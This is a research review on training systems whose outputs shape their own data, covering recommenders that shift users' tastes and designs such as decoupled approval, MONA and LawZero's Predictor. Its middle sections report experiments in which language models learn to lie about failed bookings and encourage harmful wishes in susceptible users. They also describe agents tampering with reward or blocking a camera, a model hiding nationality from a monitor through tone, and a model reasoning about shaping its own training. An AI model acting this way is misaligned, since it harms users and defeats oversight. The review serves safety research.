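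There is less agreement about the cause. Chen and colleagues found that divergence from the original model didn't always predict forgetting. In a small study, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with one trained by on-policy distillation. By another measure of distance, both had moved almost equally far from the original, but the fine-tuned model kept 83% of the original's earlier performance and the distilled model kept 95%. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to tokens in the fixed data that contradict the model's confident predictions, since these produce very large updates. Leaving the most extreme of these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting, without any new data from the model. Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting, and *CFA* (2026) proposes a remedy for this in models that handle images and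 text.

The most careful attempt so far to separate the two factors found a smaller role for the source of the data. Piskorz and colleagues distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion. They independently varied the source of the answers (student or teacher), the loss (forward or reverse divergence from the teacher), and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's answers and 73% with the teacher's. Accuracy was between 71% and 73% in every condition with the forward divergence, but ranged from 35% to 72% with the reverse divergence.

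Forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, regardless of who wrote the answers. At the higher rate, five times as large, it fell by 11.2 to 14 points.

This doesn't show that the earlier studies were wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied their training settings and still found a gap. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left the model short of the target accuracy. A teacher's probabilities for every possible next token contain far more information than a single written answer, which may be why a low learning rate was enough in the distillation experiments. The student models were also small, and none of them learned from a reward during distillation.

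Even there, students that had trained on their own answers scored 10 to 15 percentage points higher on a harder version of an arithmetic puzzle with either divergence, although the lead didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, nearly all the students switched to Spanish, except those that both wrote their own answers and used the reverse divergence, which mostly kept to English. This is probably because a Spanish-speaking teacher still predicts that an English sentence will continue in English, and the reverse divergence doesn't penalize a student much for leaving out the Spanish alternative.

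## Do systems trained on the consequences of their outputs learn to influence people?

The models in the fine-tuning and distillation experiments could not change the questions or the checker. In other experiments, the learner could change the people who scored it, most of whom were simulated by computer programs, and training gave it credit for the result.

### Recommenders and movable tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated readers whose tastes are directions on a circle. Each item of content also has a direction, and readers engage more with items closer to their tastes. They choose from a list, and usually but not always pick what suits them. A reader who sees a lot of one kind of content comes to expect more of it, and their tastes drift toward ones that such content would satisfy, though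 their current tastes limit the drift. Choices are least random around two points on the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from readers whose tastes end up there. The readers start with tastes between those two points.

One recommender learned to maximize engagement with the next choice only, and another to maximize total engagement over many choices. The researchers scored both in three ways.

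| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The reader's tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes the reader would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the readers' original tastes. It moved readers far from where they began and gathered them in one part of the circle. The short-horizon recommender pushed readers the same way, though much less far, even though it was not rewarded for later engagement. The longer horizon therefore strengthened an influence that already existed as a side effect.

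Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-horizon recommender without letting it interact with the original simulated readers. They fitted a model of how tastes change to a fixed log of 7,500 sequences of choices, then trained the recommender on readers simulated by that model, who responded to its recommendations. Tested on the original simulated readers, it scored 6.40 by their current tastes and −1.24 by their starting tastes, so it too had learned to change tastes.

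We can't infer from the simulation how common this kind of manipulation is, because Carroll and colleagues chose the conditions so that a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice.

### Polarize first, collect later

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) shows the strategy more clearly in a smaller simulation. A recommender offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Each article from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research in which exposure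 to opposing views made real social media users more polarized.

Showing the strong left user only left-wing articles would earn an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the ceiling, showing those first would earn an average of 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks.

The recommender, trained with Q-learning, found a strategy of this kind. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it inferred the user's leanings, mostly by showing centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter, it mainly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it went back to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user centrist articles, since nothing it did could change that user. The strategy also appeared with users outside the training population.

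Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender exploits its influence if it makes some recommendation that the same training wouldn't have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions. This test is stricter than checking whether opinions changed, because any recommender may change opinions by accident.

The polarizing strategy got only slightly more reward than a simple baseline, which picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had done best. About three of those ten articles would come from the opposing side, so the baseline polarized users a little too. Repeated training runs still arrived at the polarizing strategy. Its small advantage was enough because the experimenters used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. The result shows which policy maximizes the objective, but not what a large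 neural network would learn on a real site with millions of articles.

In both of these, credit for influence came through the ordinary long-term return, without the outer loop that the 2020 news-site simulation by Krueger and colleagues needed.

### Language models and the thumbs-up

A recommender can only choose among existing items, whereas a language model can write whatever gets a good reaction. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

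In each round of training, the current model held conversations, simulated users rated them, and the program labelled the especially good ones "thumbs up" and the especially bad ones "thumbs down". An algorithm called KTO then made the model more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second. As with the shop's chatbot, the new model held the next round of conversations. Preliminary runs with a variant of expert iteration, a form of filtered self-training, gave similar results.

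The four settings differed in what earned a good rating.

| Setting | What the simulated users liked | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish |
| Booking help | Not hearing about an error | To say that a failed booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | Having taken the risk, which went well in the short term | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
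| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned it.

These settings involve different kinds of influence. In the therapy and political settings, the model told users what they already wanted to hear, and the conversation ended after one reply. The advice setting comes closest to the recommender that changes its readers, because the model changed what users did, which changed their later ratings. But Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, since the risky act always led to a pleasant experience. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse than with one or two.

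### Two users in a hundred

Most people seeking help presumably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. The first group rewarded harmful encouragement and had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The second rewarded good advice and had descriptions implying that they were independent.

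When the first group was only 2% of users, the model still learned to encourage their harmful wishes, while it behaved properly with the other 98%. The effect showed little sign of weakening when the group's share was smaller, and it occurred even when the descriptions didn't label anyone as gullible.

A group's small share of users does little to protect it because the model can tell the groups apart. If the model had to give harmful encouragement to everyone or no one, the ratings of the 98% would determine which. When replies can differ between groups, the best-rated policy gives each group what it rewards. A group's size then mainly affects how quickly the model learns to handle it, much as a state's weight affects only the speed of learning when every state has its own parameters.

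Such narrow behaviour is also hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores showed no difference. The test questions didn't resemble the conversations in which the behaviour appeared.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so developers who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

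The second remedy used another language model to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In booking help, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter caught less often. In therapy conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline examples that remained. This kind of filter reduces the range of influence that training rewards, but training still rewards the influence that the filter fails to recognize.

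Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful replies as for the user's own good, sometimes after misreading the user's situation. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so these passages are weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

### What studies with real people add

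Williams and colleagues did not run a trial with real users, which would have been costly and perhaps unethical. Instead, they cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, who trained models on the approval of paid human raters. Those models could learn to mislead the raters into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

Companies have since trained on the reactions of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly on a prediction of how likely users were to leave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving this prediction moderate weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and giving it heavy weight raised the rate by 28%. With the heavy weight, the chatbot also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Training on real people's approval can therefore give a model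 an unwanted habit, though this one was far milder than those in the simulations.

Recommenders now learn from live reactions too. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training on users' actual behaviour with training on a reward model's predictions of it. Training on actual behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, and training on the predictions raised it by 0.54%. The report argues that user feedback directly reflects real preferences, which lowers the risk that the recommender will exploit errors in the reward model. This is reasonable, but feedback reflects the preferences users have when they give it, including any that the recommender has changed. Watch time can rise whether the recommender serves users' existing preferences or changes them, so these results can't distinguish between the two.

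The clearest evidence of a feedback loop among real people comes from a randomized field experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studied a content moderation campaign that a platform ran to promote social good. The campaign temporarily changed what users did, the recommender learned from the changed behaviour, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. The study used differences between users and between categories of content to separate the recommender's adaptation from persuasion or novelty. The recommender prolonged a change that the campaign had started, so the result doesn't show that training taught the recommender to start such changes itself.

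Other research measures how trained models can influence people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much participants' beliefs and decisions change. Such tests can show whether a model manipulates people, but not whether it learned to do so from human text or from being rewarded for the effects.

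Simulations support the claim that credit for influence can teach a system to influence people. Evidence from real users supports some of the steps in that process but leaves the size of the effect unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign real users to two versions of one system, one trained with credit for users' later reactions and one without, and then measure the users' views and tastes outside the system.

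### When the judge can change

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a person whose tastes, beliefs and moods determine how they score a system's actions. Those actions can change the person's tastes, beliefs and moods, and therefore the scores.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores each one at −100, but after seeing one he believes in them and scores each further one at +100. Doing nothing scores 0 and returns him to his old self. If we add up the scores Bob gives at the time, two conspiracy theories total 0 and three total +100, so showing him three or more scores higher than doing nothing. By his original scoring, the same three total −300.

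The designer therefore has to decide whose scoring counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Name | Whose scoring counts | Does it reward changing the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Yes, when the change pays off within the horizon |
| Final | The person's at the end | Yes, in Bob's case even with a single step |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Not for its own sake, but it can still favour a change or block one |
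| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Sometimes, as a means to something else |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with no effect on how it develops | No, but often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic | The person's at the present step only | Sometimes, as with clickbait |
| Privileged | That of one state of mind the designer picks | Sometimes, as a means to something else |
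| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Only if all of them think the result at least as good as inaction |

Several common methods resemble those in the riskier rows. A recommender that maximizes total clicks uses real-time scoring, because each click depends on the reader's state at that moment. Training a language model on human ratings resembles final scoring, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

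Under the initial scoring, a system can't gain by changing how a person judges outcomes, but it can still gain by influencing the person. If Bob believes in conspiracies at the start, the best policy is to keep him that way, and to convert him again if he ever recovers. The system may also change a person because their own goal requires it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him, and he becomes a poet who hates being one. Even with the scoring fixed, the data still depend on the policy, which affects what happens to the person and gets credit for it.

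Carroll and colleagues also explain why researchers have disagreed about short horizons. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can remove the incentive for influence whose reward comes later, which fits the simulation of movable tastes. But it also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that counts only the present click will favour it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

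The mathematics doesn't determine which changes in people are bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could also describe influence that seems welcome, as when a teacher gives a reluctant pupil a taste for a subject. Their two most cautious rules avoid judging which changes are bad, but in Bob's case they leave the system with no permitted action. The examples are small and assume that the designer knows exactly how people change. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would.

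### Models that reason about their own training

A model whose outputs become training data could also influence its own later versions. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research reported signs that a language model sometimes considers this possibility. In transcripts of routine tests, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its answers might be used as training data, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It then took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to, and the tasks didn't mention training or future models.

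In these transcripts, the model seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals, and act on them later.

Such reasoning can affect training only if the updates use the model's own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning and filtered self-training.

But this dependence doesn't explain why a model would reason this way, since standard updates don't reward it for the goals of later versions. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming", meaning elaborate reasoning about whether a task is a test or part of training and what the task rewards. OpenAI saw metagaming in some scenarios by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving a model's capabilities. If the guess is right, training on rewards taught the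 model to think about how it is scored, and the model extended this to thinking about how it is updated.

The guess is based on transcripts from tests, which don't show whether the reasoning ever changed a training update. Højmark and Newman want evaluators to look for that reasoning in training records.

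## Which training designs let a system act without rewarding its influence?

The simulated recommenders learned to change their readers because the readers' later clicks counted toward the reward. Several training designs leave such effects out of the reward while still letting the system act on people or the world. Researchers work out which effects a reward includes by drawing a diagram of what affects what.

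### Incentives as paths in a diagram

A causal influence diagram has nodes for the system's decision, its score, and every other variable that matters. An arrow connects two nodes if one directly affects the other. Arrows into the decision show what the system can observe before it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define a control incentive. The system has a control incentive on a variable X if choosing its effect on X separately from all its other effects would change its expected score.

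They proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the score. The system can't change X if no chain leads there from the decision, and it gains nothing by changing X if no chain leads from X to the score. The diagram contains no numbers, so a chain shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. A missing chain rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) reports that a formal definition of intention shares these graphical criteria.

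*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents diagrams of several kinds of training. In supervised prediction, the forecast and the outcome each have an arrow to the score, but no arrow runs from the forecast to the outcome. If the forecast affects the outcome, the diagram gains that arrow, and the outcome then lies on a chain from the forecast to the score. In reinforcement learning, each action has an arrow to the next state, and each state has arrows to its own reward and to the state after it, so every later state lies on a chain from the action to a reward.

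The diagram has to show only the effects that training rewards, which may be fewer than the effects the system has. The honest coin forecaster does affect the coin, but its update treats the outcome as given, so the diagram should omit the arrow from forecast to outcome. A designer can therefore remove a system's incentive to influence the world without preventing it from having any influence. In an example from Everitt, Carey and colleagues, a recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the reader's original opinions, so changing those opinions doesn't increase its reward. But if engineers fit the model to readers whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, the reward again reflects that influence.

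We also can't tell from a diagram how a trained system will behave in a new setting. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues say that a supervised system keeps acting after deployment as if its answers had no effect on the outcome. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, is less confident, and lists generalization as one way a model trained only on historical data might come to exploit its influence.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

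A counterfactual oracle answers questions but gets a score only when nobody sees its answer. In the design that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose, the program hides a small share of the answers at random. For each hidden answer, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. For every other answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads it. Its expected reward is

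Pr(hidden) · E[score | hidden]

A hidden answer can't affect the outcome, so the best answer is an accurate forecast of what happens if nobody reads it. In the bank run example, such an oracle would report how likely a run is if the newspaper prints no forecast. That question has only one right answer, instead of the three that readers' reactions had created.

That answer can be wrong about the world people live in. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network's error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on published ones didn't. (The only forecast that would have come true after publication was 10.5.)

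The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so training is slow if these are rare. People also have to find out what happened without seeing the answer. If they ask whether a treatment works and the program hides the answer, someone still has to test the treatment. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best answer might then depend on their reading the second one's. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the hiding into the system's planning model.

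### Making predictors compete

Another approach is to ask a predictor what would happen under each available action, and then choose. This removes the influence a forecast has through the choice of action, but it gives the predictor an incentive to misreport. Suppose a manager wants a project to succeed, and project A has a 0.5 chance of success while project B has a 0.25 chance. If the predictor reports both honestly, the manager picks A, and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.69. If it reports only a 0.2 chance for A and is honest about B, the manager picks B, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. Hudson recounts that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this for a single predictor if the manager always takes the action that looks best.

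Hudson uses two or more predictors and scores each by how much it beats the average of the others. The manager uses the more favourable forecast for each project. If only one predictor lies about A, the manager still picks A, and the liar's expected loss is 0.92, compared with 0.69 for its rival. If both lie, the manager picks B and they tie, but either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the manager takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, all actions alike and all predictors alike, only zero-sum rules like Hudson's can achieve this.

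The two terms of the gradient give another explanation. If the predictors make identical forecasts, their scores are equal for every outcome. The distribution term multiplies the difference between their scores by the change in the outcome's probability, so it is zero. The loss term still pushes each predictor toward accuracy.

Hudson tested this in a toy problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting the update include each forecast's effect on the decision. With ordinary scoring, forecasts across all actions soon became less accurate and the decision maker's results stopped improving, while both kept improving with zero-sum scoring. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate. When the competing forecasts came from the same model but differed slightly, it worked faster than deleting the gradient through the decision.

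The proofs assume that all predictors have the same information. A predictor that knew more than its rival about project B might gain by steering the manager toward B, although slight differences between forecasts didn't cause dishonesty in the experiment. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order, so a forecast of a disappointing lunch could still lead the professor to order a cheap dish. Forecasts for actions that the manager doesn't take may also be inaccurate, unless the manager sometimes chooses at random.

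### Scoring a different action from the one taken

A system that people score may find ways to alter the scores. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an assistant that is rewarded according to its user's satisfaction ratings and might make the user easier to satisfy. In the paper's design, the program draws two actions independently from the policy. The system carries out one, and a supervisor scores the other.

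Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the program records next. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent tampers with probability t, but the supervisor scores a separately drawn action instead of the one carried out. On average, the recorded score is 1 + 10t for "work" and 10t for "tamper". Tampering inflates both scores equally, so working stays ahead by 1 and training favours it at every value of t.

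Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The game stored each score as the distance between two blocks, and the agent could push these blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
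| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with scores the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed. Agents trained on approval of their own actions didn't seek out the blocks, since they optimized only for the current step, but they did tamper when they came across one. The remaining 6% tampering under decoupled approval is probably accidental, because it matches the rate for the agent that had nothing to gain from tampering.

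The mathematical guarantee requires tampering to add the same amount to every action's score. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own scores, such as persuading a user that persuasion is helpful. The supervisor also has to judge actions without seeing their results. In the experiments, a network trained on untampered rewards did the judging instead of a person.

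### Ignoring effects that pass through people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let the designer name the parts of the world that a system should not use as a means. They call such a part delicate if it is easy to harm on purpose and it is hard to write a good reward for it, which may be true of political beliefs. Training then calculates each action's reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default behaviour.

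In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The modified objective calculates the reward for pushing as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. This removes the incentive to push the person, but the agent still takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason.

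They also reused the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, this time with population-based training that ranked recommenders as if readers' interests had stayed at their starting point, or had developed under random recommendations. Interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because any recommender changes these simulated readers. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end.

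This design is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning side effects nobody aimed at are unlikely to do harm. The simulated readers were not stable, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that stability is hard to prove. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effect used in the objective, so designers have to use a simulator or make further assumptions. They also have to decide which parts of the world are delicate, which is an ethical question.

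### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains a system on the current step only. To keep it from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds a reward for how useful the step looks for the future. The learner maximizes

immediate reward + approval

and gets no credit for any reward that arrives later. In the earlier example, the teaser earns 0.4 at once and the summary earns 0. If an editor judges that a good summary is worth one future click, the summary scores 1 and training favours it. But suppose a story brings readers back by making them anxious, in a way the editor doesn't foresee. Ordinary training would reward it for the extra visits, whereas MONA would not.

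Farquhar and colleagues used a diagram to prove that the system has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but not on later states and rewards. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. They also proved that if approval equals the future reward an expert would obtain after the step, the trained system does at least as well as the expert.

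The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. Ordinary training led the model to write simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward, but its code did better on separate tests.

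In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The experimenters arranged for nationality to always predict the right answer and for cash flow to predict it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raising doubts about an otherwise identical English applicant. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

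The third setting was a grid in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole. It can earn the reward twice if it first obstructs a camera with another block. An agent trained on one step at a time never learned to obstruct the camera, but agents with longer horizons did.

MONA's protection depends on basing approval on whether a plan seems good rather than whether it worked. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on results. They had a frozen copy of the decision maker score each rewritten application and used that score as approval, and the model went back to hiding nationality in the tone. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high score without reporting it.

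Relying on an overseer's approval limits what the system can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that expert observers took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit within one step, such as flattery or code that just lists the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can't follow. They recommended against using it on the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' mistakes.

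### Data that still respond to the system

| Design | What still responds to the system | What its score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The world, once people read an answer | Everything that reading the answer causes |
| Joint scoring | The chosen action, and so the outcome | Gains from an outcome that is easier to predict |
| Decoupled approval | The situations it meets and the recorded scores | Score changes caused by the action it took |
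| Path-specific objective | Everything, including the delicate part | Effects that pass through the delicate part |
| MONA | All later situations | All later rewards |

Only the counterfactual oracle is scored on an outcome that its answer couldn't have changed. The other four designs train on policy-dependent data but withhold credit for some or all of the system's influence. Choosing between finished systems based on their results after release would restore that credit.

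### Would it have learned something else?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines a system as an agent if it would have adopted a different policy had its actions affected the world differently, a test that doesn't start from the data. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, a reinforcement learning policy that no longer updates generally isn't an agent, but the policy together with its training process is.

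This test and a test based on the data distribution can each flag a design that the other passes. The recommender trained on last year's click log has fixed data, so a test based on the data would pass it. But if summaries had driven last year's readers away, the log would have shown it, and training would have produced a recommender that avoids summaries. The adaptation test detects this dependence if we count the making of the log as part of the training process. Under decoupled approval, the data depend on the policy, but the average update would be the same if tampering added 20 points to the score instead of 10, so the training process doesn't adapt to the effect of tampering.

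Under MONA, training would respond to a change in a story's long-term effect on readers only if the overseer, here the editor, noticed the change and adjusted the approval. The editor and the training process adapt as a combined system, much as the thermostat and its designers do.

The adaptation test also has a weakness, because a system can adapt to a change in its influence without being rewarded for that influence. Suppose the coin's response to the forecast reverses, so that ε goes from 0.25 to −0.25. The exaggerating forecaster moves from 0.70 to 0.567. The honest forecaster also moves, from 0.633 to 0.58, because its forecast now leads to a different true chance. Both adapt, but only the exaggerating forecaster is rewarded for its influence. Kenton and colleagues avoid such cases in their proofs by assuming that agents maximize their expected score, which the honest forecaster doesn't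 do.

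## What does consequence-invariant training require of a predictor?

The honest coin forecaster has to account for how the coin responds to its forecast, but its training must not reward it for that response. Bengio and colleagues want the same of a predictor that answers questions about almost anything, including the effects of its own answers. They call this requirement consequence-invariance. They state it both as a rule for engineers and as a mathematical symmetry, and leave open how closely the two match.

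### A predictor that estimates what is true

The central component of LawZero's planned Scientist AI is the Predictor, written Q. It takes a context x and a statement y and outputs Q(y|x), the probability that y is true given x. In one of LawZero's examples, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

Training starts with a prior P₀ over possible worlds and a fixed dataset Dₙ of n observations. The target is the posterior:

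Pₙ(y|x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The prior and the data determine this number, although usually nobody could compute it exactly. The objective J is zero only if Q agrees with the posterior on every question.

Before training, a program records measurements, proofs and the results of computations in the dataset as facts. It records almost everything else as a claim that somebody made, with the source and date. The Predictor then has to treat the truth of the claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. The Predictor would learn about the people who wrote the pages, without necessarily assigning a higher probability to the Earth being flat. Bengio and colleagues also rely on this step to keep the Predictor from imitating the goals of the people in its data.

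### Answers as interventions

The design treats a released answer as an action so that the Predictor can account for its own influence without gaining from it. The Predictor describes what the action would cause, and training does not depend on whether the result is good or bad.

The notation do(Q̃(y|x) = q) means that someone sets the released answer to q, whatever the network computed. In the example of the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, a well-informed forecaster's choice to announce 0.9 is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. If someone simply sets the announcement to 0.9, it is no evidence about the bank's past and only affects what depositors do next. When a question contains a do, the Predictor must therefore change its probabilities only for future events. This rule forbids the mistake the imitator made when it took its own choice of slot machine as evidence about the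 machines.

Bengio and colleagues require both that the Predictor answer such questions correctly and that no training signal flow back to it through an imagined release. They suggest teaching it with small, deliberately created situations in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately is an open problem.

The objective, the update rule and the choice between checkpoints also must not reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. Training can penalize the Predictor for misjudging the chance of a bank run, but not for giving an answer that would cause one. Engineers can compare checkpoints by their fit to Dₙ, but not by their accuracy after release.

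A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for an answer that Q would still give after taking the answer's release into account. If several qualify, as in the bank example, it chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. It also uses Q to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of some designated harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The scaffold therefore acts on consequences, but its decisions never feed into Q's training.

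### Shuffling the future

The formal requirement uses shuffles of possible worlds. A shuffle σ reversibly pairs each world with another. It must leave the past unchanged and give every event the same prior probability as its shuffled counterpart.

Suppose a fair coin tossed tomorrow will decide whether town A or town B gets a hospital. One shuffle reverses the toss and everything that follows from it. If y is the statement that A gets the hospital, σy is the statement that B gets it. Bengio and colleagues apply the idea at three levels:

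| What is invariant | Condition | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor | Q(y given x) = Q(σy given σx) | It gives A and B the same probability |
| An objective | J(Q) = J(σQ) | Forecasting 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B scores the same as the reverse |
| A training process | An update from Q to Q′ is as likely as one from σQ to σQ′ | Moving from 0.6 to 0.55 for A is as likely as moving from 0.6 to 0.55 for B |

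Here σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer its shuffled version. Bengio and colleagues require only that the objective and the training process treat Q and σQ alike. They don't require the Predictor itself to be invariant during training, because a network with random starting parameters will almost certainly favour one town by accident.

The posterior is invariant, and the proof takes four lines. The data lie in the past, so a shuffle leaves them alone and σDₙ = Dₙ. With ∧ for "and",

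Pₙ(σy|σx) = P₀(σy ∧ σx ∧ Dₙ) / P₀(σx ∧ Dₙ)

= P₀(σ(y ∧ x ∧ Dₙ)) / P₀(σ(x ∧ Dₙ))

= P₀(y ∧ x ∧ Dₙ) / P₀(x ∧ Dₙ)

= Pₙ(y|x)

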